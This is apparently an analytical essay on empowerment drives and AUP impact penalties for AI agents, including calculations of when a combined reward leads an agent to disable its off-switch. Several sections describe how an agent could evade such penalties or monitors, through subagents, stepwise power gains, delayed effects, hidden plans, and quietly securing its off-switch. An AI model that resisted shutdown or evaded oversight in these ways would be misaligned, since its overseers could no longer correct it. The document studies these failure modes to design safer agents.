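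The ranking becomes more useful when an agent has a chance at near-absolute power, since almost any agent would want the ability to bring about almost any outcome. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to predict more about an AI system that could dominate the world than about one among many rivals. He also observes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants proof before taking precautions, but Tarsney doesn't claim that real systems' goals will be anything like random.

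### When the reward is for options

An empowerment drive removes the basis for several of these criticisms. Rearrangements of the reward function no longer matter, because the designer rewards options directly. It is also a much smaller step from saying that options are useful to saying that the agent will pursue them, since the agent needs no further goal to have a reason to seek them. Other rewards can still outweigh the empowerment bonus, as Thorstad's scruples outweigh the money in the bank.

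Thorstad's confidence in moral understanding also helps less here. He accepts that designers could badly misspecify a goal if they had to write it as a simple formula, but he is optimistic about systems that learn what people mean from language. An empowerment bonus is a formula, so an agent given one would lose reward when people switched it off, even if it fully understood why they might want to.

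Empowerment also fills the gaps in Tarsney's ranking, because every state has a definite number of bits once the designer has chosen a sensor and a horizon. An agent rewarded for bits prefers the state with more. The number of bits therefore predicts the agent's behaviour, whether or not it matches anyone's idea of power.

Dreamland, however, becomes a better fix for an empowerment-maximising agent. Such an agent treats two states as different if its sensor can tell them apart, so it has no reason to dismiss the sheep-counting states as much the same. A Dreamland of 1,024 states, each one step from every other, offers ten bits of empowerment at a horizon of one step, more than an open floor offers at ten steps. The designer could probably lure the agent there, but the agent would then be useless for its task. The lure would also fail if the agent could build something larger outside.

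A drive to hold options does not necessarily lead an agent to disempower humanity. Thorstad reports an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. This applies to an empowerment drive too, because people can respond to the agent in many distinguishable ways. But the drive gives no weight to whether those responses are good for people, and people who can switch the agent off also threaten its options. Power also need not be a contest. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who would each go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Power becomes a contest when people want different things and won't defer. None of the theorems shows how often a drive for options would lead an agent into such a contest.

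### Whether AUP prevents power-seeking

An empowerment drive strengthens an agent's tendency to gather options, while AUP is meant to weaken it. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner's 2018 post, sorts departures from inaction into two kinds. Some use up options, as when an agent spends all its materials on one goal. Others help with many goals and increase what the agent can attain, as when it acquires money or prevents its own shutdown. Because power helps with nearly every goal, gaining it should change how well the agent could do on nearly any auxiliary reward function, so the designer doesn't need to list the forms power might take.

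This argument rests on weaker assumptions than the argument for catastrophe. Thorstad doubts that agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but he grants that power would help with many goals, and AUP depends only on that usefulness. If the critics are right about what agents pursue, the penalty may be unnecessary, but it would still detect power.

The post turns the argument into a guarantee by measuring penalties against a small reference action, such as making one paperclip. Suppose making a paperclip changes the auxiliary values by 0.001 on average, and the designer allows ten paperclips' worth of change, so the agent divides every penalty by 0.01. If disabling the off-switch raises the average auxiliary value from 0 to 0.5, the scaled penalty is 50. In the post, task utility never exceeds 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty, so the agent will never choose an action with a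 scaled penalty above 1. The guarantee holds only if the agent predicts the shutdown and the penalty includes the gain, even when its effects are delayed or the agent gains power in small steps.

Whether the penalty registers a gain in power depends on the auxiliary functions. Tarsney distinguishes the power to make an outcome more likely from the power to rule one out. Suppose that doing nothing leaves ten outcomes equally likely, and each auxiliary function gives 1 for one of them. Gaining the first power raises each attainable value by 0.15, while gaining the second raises it by only 0.011. If each function instead gives 1 for avoiding a particular outcome, the increases are 0.017 and 0.1. A designer who used only functions that reward reaching an outcome could therefore penalize an agent too little for gaining the power to rule one out.

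A gain that serves only the main task could escape the penalty altogether. The theorem in the 2018 post rules this out when the auxiliary set contains every computable goal, but no real set does. The post mentions self-improvements that work only while the agent is pursuing its own goal. Elsewhere, it suggests fixing this by using the task reward as the only auxiliary function. The agent would then try to earn reward without changing its ability to earn it, so any improvement in that ability would incur a penalty. Turner thought this might work but did not test it there.

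The post's other defence is intent verification, which penalises any action that does not make the task more attainable than doing nothing would. It targets strategies for gaming the penalty, such as delaying an effect until the agent has stopped counting effects, or hiding the agent's plans so that people do not react to them. An agent with no penalty would have no reason to take these steps. But a power gain that serves the task makes the task more attainable, so the simplest version of intent verification would not penalise it.

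### The subagent objection

The penalty measures the abilities of one particular agent. Armstrong argues in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* that an agent can often build a subagent without triggering the penalty, and that the subagent can then become very powerful without triggering it either.

Suppose the sweeping robot builds a helper. If the helper would fetch the storeroom key on request, the robot could reach the storeroom more easily, and AUP would penalise the change. But the robot could design the helper to cancel such changes by assisting with auxiliary goals that have become harder and obstructing those that have become easier. If the storeroom was worth 0.729 to the robot when it did nothing, the helper would obstruct the robot just enough to keep the value at 0.729. The penalty would then be zero, even if the helper gathered as much power as it could use for sweeping.

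The 2018 post argues that creating a powerful successor has about as much impact as being one, because AUP penalizes changes regardless of who is to blame for them. This holds if the successor alters what the original agent can attain, but Armstrong's subagent works to keep that unchanged. Intent verification might catch the subagent hindering the first robot, since that doesn't help with the floor. But it would have to examine small steps, because "build a helper" does serve the task if the designer treats it as a single action.

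A better reply is that the robot is penalised for every step of the construction, and a half-built helper can't yet cancel any of that penalty. The objection therefore shows a gap in the penalty, but not that an agent could always exploit it. There is also no proof that a capable agent couldn't. The gap exists because AUP uses the agent's abilities as a proxy for people's, and with a subagent, the robot's abilities can stay the same while people lose theirs. Turner considered measuring what people can attain instead, but found this too complicated and thought that the agent's own attainable utilities gave better behaviour.

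### Power that arrives by default

AUP also needs a no-op with a sensible meaning, and the 2018 post lists its heavy reliance on counterfactuals among its flaws. The earlier example of the car on a winding road showed that harmful inaction can hide damage, and inaction can also hide gains in power. Suppose a program manages a company's servers and receives a hundred more each week on a fixed schedule. Its attainable utility would rise even if it did nothing, so AUP doesn't penalize the increase and would penalize the program for declining the servers.

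AUP also doesn't penalize an agent for keeping great power that it has from the start. According to the post, an agent with a solar system's worth of computing hardware would probably have about the same impact budget as one with less hardware, although it might make several times as many paperclips with that budget. AUP can discourage an agent from acting to gain power, but it doesn't reduce the power that the designer or the surroundings provide.

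A designer can respond by choosing a safer default, giving the agent little power to begin with, and relaxing a strict penalty only gradually. But the designer must then judge what starting point is safe, and the penalty was supposed to reduce the need for that judgment. In his dissertation four years later, Turner describes AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

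### Empowerment in language-model agents

The theorems and the arguments about AUP concern idealised agents. But in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) measured empowerment in agents built on language models. These agents read a description of their situation and reply with an action in words. The paper's measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between the agent's present action and the state at a random later time, with nearer times more likely.

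This is hard to measure in text because different sentences can describe the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2". Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, first converts each text into a list of numbers so that similar descriptions end up close together. Neural networks then learn to pick out the true future from a set of decoys, both with and without the agent's action as input. The average difference between the scores with and without the action estimates how much information the action provides about the future.

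The researchers tested the method on 800 recorded runs of text versions of two puzzles, where they could compute the correct values directly. GPT-4o-mini moved around a 5 × 5 grid containing boxes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves four disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the directly computed values. The method remained accurate when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, while direct counting became much less accurate.

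On the grid, empowerment was very low when fixed boxes confined the agent to two squares, higher when there was a way out, and higher still when the agent could push the boxes. In Tower of Hanoi, empowerment was higher when the disks were spread over several rods than when they were all on one. Valid moves, such as stepping into an empty square, had significantly higher empowerment than attempts to walk into a box or make an illegal move. The high-empowerment actions in these puzzles are therefore mostly ordinary, competent moves.

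Song and colleagues also report a strong correlation between empowerment and average task performance, in the puzzles and in more realistic web-browsing and tool-use tasks. When they made the puzzles harder by adding boxes or disks, the agents' empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum and their rewards fell too. They suggest using high-empowerment actions to find pivotal moments in an agent's behaviour, which could help people monitor the agent.

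The researchers asked the agents to reach particular goals and gave them no reward for empowerment, so a high score is evidence of influence and skill, not of a drive for power. A low score can mislead too, because predictable actions carry little information even when the agent could have acted differently, as with the robot that always pushes the door. An agent that had quietly secured its own off-switch and then kept working predictably could also score low. A monitor looking for power-seeking would need to estimate the options an agent has as well as the ones it uses.

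## Combining the drive and the penalty in one agent

A designer might want an agent that stays ready for tasks it hasn't received yet but doesn't accumulate power in the meantime. The most direct approach is to add both terms to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + β × empowerment bonus − λ × AUP penalty

The weights β and λ set the strength of the drive and of the penalty. No one appears to have trained an agent on this sum. The closest experiment, in *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019), included the drive but no impact penalty. An agent had to reach a goal in a box divided by a thick wall, using either a narrow tunnel near the goal or a wider one farther away. The agent received a reward for reaching the goal plus β times its own empowerment, which was lower in the narrow tunnel because the agent had less control there. The empowerment bonus could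 make the agent prefer the longer, safer route.

Calculation can fill some of the gap. The calculations below are worked examples and not published results, except where they name a source.

### When both terms measure the same quantity

Let Δ be the change in the agent's options when it acts, compared with doing nothing, and suppose that both terms measure Δ. Together they contribute

βΔ − λ|Δ|

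For a gain this equals (β − λ)Δ, and for a loss it equals −(β + λ)|Δ|. If β is 0.6 and λ is 0.4, the agent's reward rises by 0.2 for each unit gained and falls by 1 for each unit lost. If the designer swaps the weights, the reward falls by 0.2 for each unit gained and still falls by 1 for each unit lost.

Both the drive and the penalty discourage losses. When the penalty's weight λ exceeds the drive's weight β, the agent refuses every gain unless the task reward makes up for the net penalty. When β exceeds λ, the thousandth unit gained is worth as much as the first, so the agent seeks options without limit. Changing the weights makes these tendencies stronger or weaker, but no choice of weights makes the agent gather a moderate number of options and stop.

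When the drive and the penalty have equal weights, they cancel for gains in attainable utility and together subtract 2λ for each unit lost. This is the losses-only version of AUP with its weight doubled. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent with a losses-only penalty disabled its off-switch. An equally weighted drive therefore removes the penalty on gains, which was supposed to keep the agent correctable.

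### Growth in small steps

Empowerment grows with the logarithm of the number of options the agent has, while AUP's scaled penalty grows linearly with the proportional gain in attainable utility.

Suppose the agent can reach k states in one step if it does nothing first, and K states if it acts, including all of the original k. There is one auxiliary function for each state, which gives 1 if the agent can get there on the next step. PENALTY is then K − k and SCALE is k, so the scaled penalty is λx, where x = (K − k)/k is the proportional gain. If the designer pays the bonus once, on the final state, and there is no discounting, the two terms add up to

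β log₂(1 + x) − λx

The table applies this formula, with β = λ = 1, to an agent that triples its options either in one step or in four.

| Change in options | Proportional gain | Bonus | Penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 12 | 2.000 | 1.585 | 2.000 | −0.415 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.250 | 0.322 | 0.250 | +0.072 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.400 | 0.485 | 0.400 | +0.085 |
| 7 to 9 | 0.286 | 0.363 | 0.286 | +0.077 |
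| 9 to 12 | 0.333 | 0.415 | 0.333 | +0.082 |
| All four steps | | 1.585 | 1.269 | +0.316 |

The agent refuses the leap but accepts the steps, although both end with the same 12 options. The bonus is the same in both cases because it depends only on where the agent ends up. The penalty is smaller for the steps because the stepwise baseline resets after each one, so the next gain is a smaller proportion of a larger total.

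With these weights, the agent accepts any step that increases its options by less than 100%. Steps that increase them by about 44% score highest, and 38 of these would take the agent from 4 options to more than 4 million. A rollout wouldn't stop this growth, because it assumes the agent does nothing after each action and so leaves out the steps the agent plans to take next.

When the steps are very small, the total penalty for multiplying the agent's options by some factor approaches λ times the natural logarithm of that factor. The bonus is β times the base-2 logarithm, which is 1.44 times the natural logarithm. The penalty therefore stops all growth if λ is more than 1.44 times β. Below that value, it slows the growth of the agent's options without capping their number. Some gains can't be divided into small steps. For example, unlocking a door with eight rooms behind it would add all eight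 at once, so the agent would leave it shut.

### The off-switch under both terms

AUP alone does little to deter an agent from preventing its own shutdown when shutdown seems unlikely, because the expected change in attainable utility is then small. Adding the empowerment drive makes this problem worse.

Suppose an agent has E bits of empowerment while it is on and none once it is off. Someone will switch it off with probability p unless it disables the switch. Disabling the switch raises the expected bonus by βEp. It also raises each attainable utility from a fraction 1 − p of its full value to the whole of it, for a penalty of λp/(1 − p). Even without any task reward, the agent does better to disable the switch whenever

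p < 1 − λ/(βE)

With equal weights and four options (two bits), the agent disables the switch if the chance of shutdown is below 50%. With 1,024 options (ten bits), it disables the switch if the chance is below 90%. An agent that has gathered many options is therefore harder to switch off under the combined reward, even if the penalty includes the full effect of shutdown.

### Limiting the total

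A designer can stop growth in small steps by measuring every gain from the same starting point. With the baseline fixed at the initial four options, reaching 12 has a penalty of 2 however the agent gets there. The score β log₂(1 + x) − λx is then highest at

x = β/(λ ln 2) − 1

With equal weights, the best gain in options is 44%, so an agent that starts with four does best to stop at six. To let it triple its options, the designer would set β to about 2.1 times λ. The optimum is a compromise between the two terms because each further option adds less value than the last but carries the same penalty.

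But a fixed baseline brings back the incentive to undo results. Suppose the robot's task is to open a storeroom, which gives it 12 options. After it collects the task reward, the two terms add up to −0.415 with 12 options and +0.085 with six. If it can lock away enough of what it just opened to leave six, it gains 0.5 each time the designer applies both terms. A task reward that depends on the state of the world could prevent this. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) suggests such a reward for a similar case. Here, the designer would reward the robot at every step while the storeroom stays open, and the robot would leave it open if this reward were more than 0.5 per step.

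The designer can also keep the stepwise baseline but fix the scale by always dividing by the original four options. Going from four options to five then has a penalty of 0.25, and so does going from 11 to 12. The bonus for one more option falls below 0.25 once the agent has six, so it stops there too. Giving options up again would bring another penalty, so the agent has no reason to undo its work. Turner's agent in SafeLife already had a penalty of this kind, because he divided by the number of auxiliary functions instead of by SCALE. Options that arrive by default are still not penalized.

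### When the agent receives the bonus

The discussion so far assumes that the agent receives the bonus once. Designers more often give an intrinsic reward at every step, and Belikov writes the reward for empowerment as a discounted sum over all steps. AUP with a stepwise baseline penalizes a gain only on the step where the agent makes it. If the agent keeps the gain forever, the bonus adds up to 1/(1 − γ) times its single-step value, which is 10 times at γ = 0.9 and 250 times at γ = 0.996.

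With equal weights and γ = 0.9, the agent would then accept any leap that multiplies its options by less than about 60, including the leap from 4 options to 12. The designer could raise λ to compensate, but the right value depends on how long the agent will keep each option, which the designer may not know.

Giving the bonus only at the end of the task avoids this multiplication. The agent then has no reason to linger where it has many options, but it still has a reason to finish with options it doesn't need. For example, the sweeping robot would end its shift holding the storeroom key. Discounting also makes a late bonus smaller relative to an early penalty.

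The designer can also reward the agent for changes in empowerment. The table shows what one extra bit of empowerment is worth at γ = 0.9 if the agent gains it on the first step. E is the empowerment of the current state, and E′ is the empowerment of the next state.

| How the designer pays | Reward on each step | Value of one extra bit |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | βE′ | 10β if the agent keeps it forever |
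| Once, at the end | βE′ on the last step, otherwise 0 | 0.39β after ten steps |
| For the change | β(E′ − E) | β if the agent keeps it forever |
| As a potential difference | β(γE′ − E) | 0 |

The last two rows differ only by the factor γ, but this factor determines whether the agent has a lasting drive for options.

### A bonus that leaves the goal unchanged

Reward shaping, which means adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns, can easily change what the agent learns to do. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a simulated bicycle that loses 1 on every step and earns 100 at a goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. The agent can then go back and forth forever, gaining 1 per round trip, without ever reaching the goal. The slides also quote a real experiment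 in which a bicycle agent, rewarded for riding towards its goal, rode in circles around its starting point.

The solution is to take back the bonus when the agent goes back. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

when the agent moves from s to s′. In the bicycle example there is no discounting, so each step back now costs 4 and a round trip loses 2, exactly as it would without any bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a term never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is that it lowers the Q-value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and so leaves their order unchanged. The same subtraction applies to the value of any policy, so Klassen notes that policies that are nearly optimal with the bonus are also nearly optimal without it.

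Now let Φ be β times empowerment. At γ = 0.9, an action that raises empowerment from zero to one bit earns a bonus of 0.9β. The agent then loses 0.1β on every later step that it stays at one bit. These deductions have a discounted total of 0.9β, which cancels the bonus. If the agent instead gives up the bit on the next step, it loses β on that step, which is also worth 0.9β after discounting. The agent is therefore rewarded as soon as it finds the key, but later deductions cancel that reward whatever it does with the key.

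This lets one agent combine the drive and the penalty without contradiction. If the base reward is the task reward minus the AUP penalty, adding empowerment as a potential leaves the optimal policies for that reward unchanged. A robot that would have refused the key because of the penalty still refuses it once it has fully learned the task. However, the drive no longer makes the agent prepare for unknown tasks and can only help it learn its present one.

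How much an empowerment potential helps depends on the task. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, since learning then becomes easy. Empowerment is a good substitute if the goal lies behind a locked door, because empowerment peaks at the key and then at the door. If the goal is in a dead end, an empowerment potential guides the agent away from it at first.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any change to the reward other than adding a potential difference or rescaling can make the agent's policy suboptimal in some MDP, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Most intrinsic rewards are not potential differences, and *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) warns that they may therefore change the optimal policy.

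### Where the shaping theorem stops

The original theorem requires Φ to be a fixed function of the state. In large worlds, a neural network has to estimate empowerment, and its estimates change as it learns. Suppose the network estimates a state's empowerment at one bit when the agent arrives, so the agent receives 0.9β. The network then revises its estimate to half a bit. If the agent now leaves for a state with no empowerment, it loses only 0.5β, or 0.45β after discounting. The agent therefore gains a net 0.45β from the error in the estimate.

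Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*. They point out that many intrinsic rewards are complex, trained functions that depend on more variables than the earlier theory allowed. They extended the theorem to a wider class of functions and developed a method for converting an intrinsic reward into a potential-based form. They tested the method on the *Door Key* task and on another gridworld, *Cliff Walking*. It kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could also speed up training.

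The shaping rewards in an episode of N steps add up to γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). If the agent can influence the potential of the last state, it has a reason to finish with a high one, just as it would if it received a bonus at the end. The conversion therefore needs a condition on the final potential to rule this out. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes the conversion as subtracting all the agent's accumulated intrinsic reward at the last step of an episode. It also requires that the bonus for a step not depend on the agent's later actions.

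A correction that arrives so late may be hard to learn from. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 500 steps, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step requires a deduction of about 150 at the last. The agent has to learn that the deduction is for something it did 499 steps earlier. The method also doesn't apply to an agent that works continuously, because there is no last step.

The guarantee also applies only to the result of learning, not to behaviour during learning. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) states that such a bonus can't mislead an agent that has converged to an optimal policy. Before that point, the bonus does affect behaviour, as it is meant to. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial Q-values include the potential. For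 a broad class of policies, the two agents' behaviour is indistinguishable.

A potential based on empowerment therefore works like an initial belief that having options is valuable, which experience gradually corrects. Suppose the agent initially values a worthless action at 1, and each attempt cuts the estimate by 10%. The agent has to try the action 22 times before the estimate falls below 0.1. This does no harm in a simulator, but an agent that learns in the real world might gather power 22 times before it learned not to. AUP doesn't cover this period either, since Turner and colleagues say they focus on the consequences of the optimal policy and leave mistakes during training to other methods.

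### Penalising only losses

If the penalty applies only to losses, the two terms never conflict. The agent's reward rises by β for each unit gained and falls by β + λ for each unit lost, so it would take the key and then guard it.

But nothing in this design limits the agent's growth. When doing nothing would lead to shutdown, the drive rewards the agent for disabling its off switch, and the penalty for doing so is zero. The combination is therefore worse than a losses-only penalty alone. The combined design suits an agent that can't gain much, such as a program whose operators fix its permissions from outside.

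Penalising only reductions in empowerment would be simpler, but Krakovna and colleagues reject it because the agent could exchange one option for another without being penalised, as with the two wings of the building.

### Capping power

With a cap, the designer sets a limit instead of trading off two weights. The nearest published model, from *Goal-Directed Empowerment* by Catenacci Volpi and Polani, puts the limit on the task. Their agent maximises empowerment, but considers only distributions over action sequences whose average Q-value for the task is above a threshold. They compute the result using a version of the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm with an extra term that favours actions that serve the task.

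Suppose an agent at a crossroads can go in four directions, and only one of them leads to a reward of 1. With no threshold on the average Q-value, its empowerment is two bits. With a threshold of 0.7, the agent must choose the rewarded direction with probability at least 0.7, so it can keep at most 1.36 bits. At a threshold of 1, it must always choose that direction, and its goal-directed empowerment is zero. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, who did not have a safety penalty in mind, use the measure to study how much empowerment an agent gives up by committing to a goal. They argue that staying empowered can be worth losing some reward when goals change often and unexpectedly.

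To limit power, the designer would constrain the agent's options instead. For example, the bonus could stop increasing at three bits, or eight options. An agent with four options would then grow to eight and stop, whether in one leap or in small steps, because the cap applies to the total and not to each change. It would have no reason to destroy options above the cap, as it might if the designer forbade it to hold more than three bits.

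The difficulty is choosing what to measure. With a long horizon, a cap often has no useful setting. In the 10 × 10 maze, an agent that looks 100 steps ahead has 6.64 bits of empowerment in every cell, so a cap of seven bits restricts nothing and a cap of six is exceeded everywhere. A short horizon leaves out slow ways of gaining power. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much the options matter to people, as in the example of the button that cuts off a million houses.

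A cap also doesn't make the agent accept shutdown, since it would still lose all three bits of empowerment. But the cap limits the bonus at stake, so a designer who gives the bonus only once can make β small enough that the reward for an ordinary task outweighs it.

### The drive in training, the penalty in deployment

The two terms also can't conflict if they apply at different times. An agent could learn with the drive in a simulator, where gaining options harms nobody, and then work in the real world under an AUP penalty, without the empowerment drive.

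Turner and colleagues suggest something similar, but without empowerment. They imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, and then to make widgets with factory equipment. They would then give it a more ambitious task, using the Q-functions from its earlier tasks as the auxiliary set. The agent would incur a penalty for damaging vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, without anyone having to list these harms.

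An empowerment drive could improve the first phase. AUP's penalty depends on the accuracy of its auxiliary Q-values, and an agent that learns them largely by exploring at random, as in the gridworlds and SafeLife, will rarely get through a locked door. It won't learn which actions put the storeroom out of reach, so it won't penalize those actions. A drive that leads it to the key and through the door would give it better estimates.

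Whether the drive ends with training depends on how the agent makes decisions. A planner that calculates its actions from the current reward function will follow a new reward as soon as the designer changes it, but a neural network that learned its behaviour under the old reward may keep gathering options out of habit. Krakovna and Kramar's argument about goals that fit the training rewards applies here, because valuing options for their own sake fits the rewards of this first phase very well. The designer can reduce the risk with a further period of training in which β falls to zero and λ rises, as λ did in SafeLife.

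The agent also keeps its skills. If it has practised opening doors and getting around obstacles, it can do more when it starts work than an agent trained only on sweeping. AUP doesn't penalize the agent for these abilities, because it already has them by then.

### Paying only for what would have remained

Krakovna and colleagues start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The researchers therefore reward the agent for its ability to carry out possible future tasks:

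bonus(s) = β × D(s) × average of V_i(s)

Each future task i is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. V_i(s) is the reachability of that state from s, which is γ raised to the number of steps needed to get there. D(s) is 1 in the state where the current task ends and 1 − γ in every earlier state. The discounted sum of these weights is 1 however long the task takes, so the agent can't collect more of the same bonus by delaying. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that without discounting, the agent receives the bonus only at the end.

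This is a drive for options, measured as average attainable utility, and it has the faults of one. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "interference incentive" for any case in which the bonus alone would make the agent depart from a default course of action, such as doing nothing. In their smallest example, the world moves by default from state 0 to state 1 and can never return. An agent that blocks the move keeps both states within reach. They show that the agent will block it if

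F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1)

where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities of the two future tasks. At γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless task 1 is at least 100 times as likely as task 0. The same incentive would lead it to take the sushi off the conveyor belt.

To remove this incentive, they compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default course from the beginning. Both then attempt the same future task, and the agent earns the reward only when both have reached the goal. In a deterministic world, V_i(s) becomes

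min(V_i(s), V_i(s′))

where s′ is the state the default course would have led to. The agent receives credit for a future ability only up to what the default would have preserved. If the caretaker is about to take the key away, the default value of entering the storeroom is zero, and a robot that grabs the key earns nothing for it. If the robot had the key from the start and drops it down a drain, its value falls from 0.81 to zero and it loses all the credit. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in deterministic worlds, no policy earns a larger bonus than the default course.

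They tested the design in five small worlds, including the sushi belt and the movable box from the relative-reachability experiments. A third has a vase on the shortest path. The remaining two are versions of the puzzle *Sokoban*, in which the agent collects coins and can save time by pushing boxes against walls, where they get stuck. For comparison, one agent received a bonus only for remaining able to return to its starting state. They gave the bonus the highest weight that still let the agent complete its task. The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per episode.

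| Bonus | Sushi taken | Vase broken | Box stuck | Two-box puzzle | Three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no baseline, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with baseline, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

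As in the earlier box test, rewarding the ability to return made no difference when the task required an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin. The baseline made a difference only in the sushi world, where it removed the interference. The exact method ran out of memory on the largest puzzle, and the neural network that replaced it was less reliable, leaving about one of the three boxes stuck per episode.

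The design turns out to be a combination of the drive and the penalty. For any two numbers,

min(V, V′) = ½V + ½V′ − ½|V − V′|

The first term rewards the agent for its own attainable utility. The last is an AUP-style penalty, with the same weight, on any change from the baseline. The middle term depends only on the default course, so the agent can't influence it. For each task, rewarding abilities only up to the baseline is therefore the same as adding the first and last terms with equal weights, and the result again leaves gains neutral and penalises losses. Krakovna and colleagues confirm that in deterministic worlds, rewarding abilities this way creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

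Because the design works task by task, the agent can't make up for one lost ability by gaining another. The design also doesn't reward growth in the agent's abilities, whether sudden or gradual. An agent with this bonus gathers options only if they help with its current task.

The agent may still disable its off-switch. If the default course ends in shutdown and the agent can't act afterwards, every default value is zero, so the bonus is zero whether the agent accepts shutdown or prevents it. The bonus therefore gives the agent no reason to disable the switch, but the task usually does, and no penalty offsets that incentive. None of the five worlds contained an off-switch.

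Running the default course from the beginning also brings back the incentive to undo results, though Krakovna and colleagues argue that an agent should sometimes undo what it has done. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. With a stepwise baseline, the broken vase becomes the default outcome as soon as the door is open, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. It does have that incentive if the baseline runs from the start, because the vase is intact in that baseline. They rely on the task reward to protect the results the designer wants to keep.

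Chance events are harder to handle. Suppose a person walks into the room one time in ten and knocks over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and avoid breaking the vase on the others. To do this, it would need to know which case it was in. Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to give it this information outside a simulator, which can replay the same random events with and without the agent.

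## Objectives that empower the human instead of the agent

All the designs discussed so far measure what the agent itself can do. A human-empowerment objective instead rewards an AI system for what a person can do. To build one, a designer keeps the definition of empowerment but changes whose actions enter the channel:

E_human(s) = max I(A_human; S_human)

A_human is a sequence of the person's actions, and S_human is what the person senses afterwards. The robot still chooses only its own actions, and it prefers those that lead to states where E_human is high.

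Suppose a person stands at the locked storeroom door and can push or wait, while the robot holds the key. Pushing does nothing, so the person has zero bits of one-step empowerment. If the robot unlocks the door, the person has one bit. The robot gets no reward for holding the key unless holding it changes what the person can bring about.

The robot's later behaviour is also part of the channel. If it leaves the door locked but opens it whenever the person pushes, the person again has one bit. If it opens the door for only a random half of the pushes, the person has 0.32 bits, the same as with the lock that jams half the time. The objective therefore rewards the robot for being predictable as well as for helping.

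An agent that computes its own empowerment already knows its actions and sensors. To compute a person's empowerment, it must recognise which things around it are people, know what the person can do and perceive, and predict the effects of the person's actions, including how the agent itself will respond. It doesn't need to know what the person wants, which is the main attraction of the approach.

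### In place of the Three Laws

Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, apply this idea to the rules that Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots. A robot may not harm a person or let one come to harm, must obey people unless this breaks the first law, and must protect itself unless this breaks either of the others. A robot can't apply these rules directly, because even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. Salge and Polani therefore propose a measure of influence for each law:

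| Law | Measure | Channel |
|---|---|---|
| First: protect people | Human empowerment | From the person's actions to what the person senses |
| Second: obey people | Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | From the person's actions to what the robot senses |
| Third: protect itself | Robot empowerment | From the robot's actions to what the robot senses |

Maximizing a person's empowerment includes protecting them, because injury or death takes away their influence on the world. In one simulation, a laser beam stops a person from crossing a room, but the robot can safely block it. When the person is near enough to cross, their empowerment is highest if the robot stands in the beam. Their empowerment is low when the robot stands right beside them, because the robot is in their way. The designers didn't write any rule about lasers or about giving people space.

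Human empowerment doesn't keep the robot within reach, since all positions too far away to affect the person have the same value. Transfer empowerment gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can influence it. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, and transfer empowerment is highest where the robot has a clear view of the person. Transfer empowerment doesn't depend on which response the robot gives to which movement, as long as it responds consistently. A person could learn to direct the robot by gesture, although Salge and Polani acknowledge that this is far from obeying a spoken order.

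The measures for the second and third laws can conflict. If the robot shuts down whenever a person comes too close, someone standing near it can decide whether it keeps running. Transfer empowerment rises in the ring around the person where the robot's own empowerment starts to fall. Salge and Polani explain that control over any one thing is limited, so if the person fully controls the robot's position, the robot cannot control it.

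The three measures are meant as rough guides to behaviour, secondary to the robot's main job, and not as a complete ethics. They suit short-term interactions best. A robot that looks a few steps ahead may catch someone who is about to fall, but it can't recognise when a restriction now would leave people better off years later.

### A companion in a game

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, combined similar measures in a computer-controlled companion for a dungeon game. At each turn, the companion picks the action with the highest expected value of

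0.5 × player's empowerment + 0.3 × transfer empowerment + 0.2 × its own empowerment

Transfer empowerment here measures how much the companion's actions can affect what the player senses, so it rewards the companion for staying where it can affect the player. Guckelsberger and colleagues chose the weights by experiment, and the companion looks two actions ahead.

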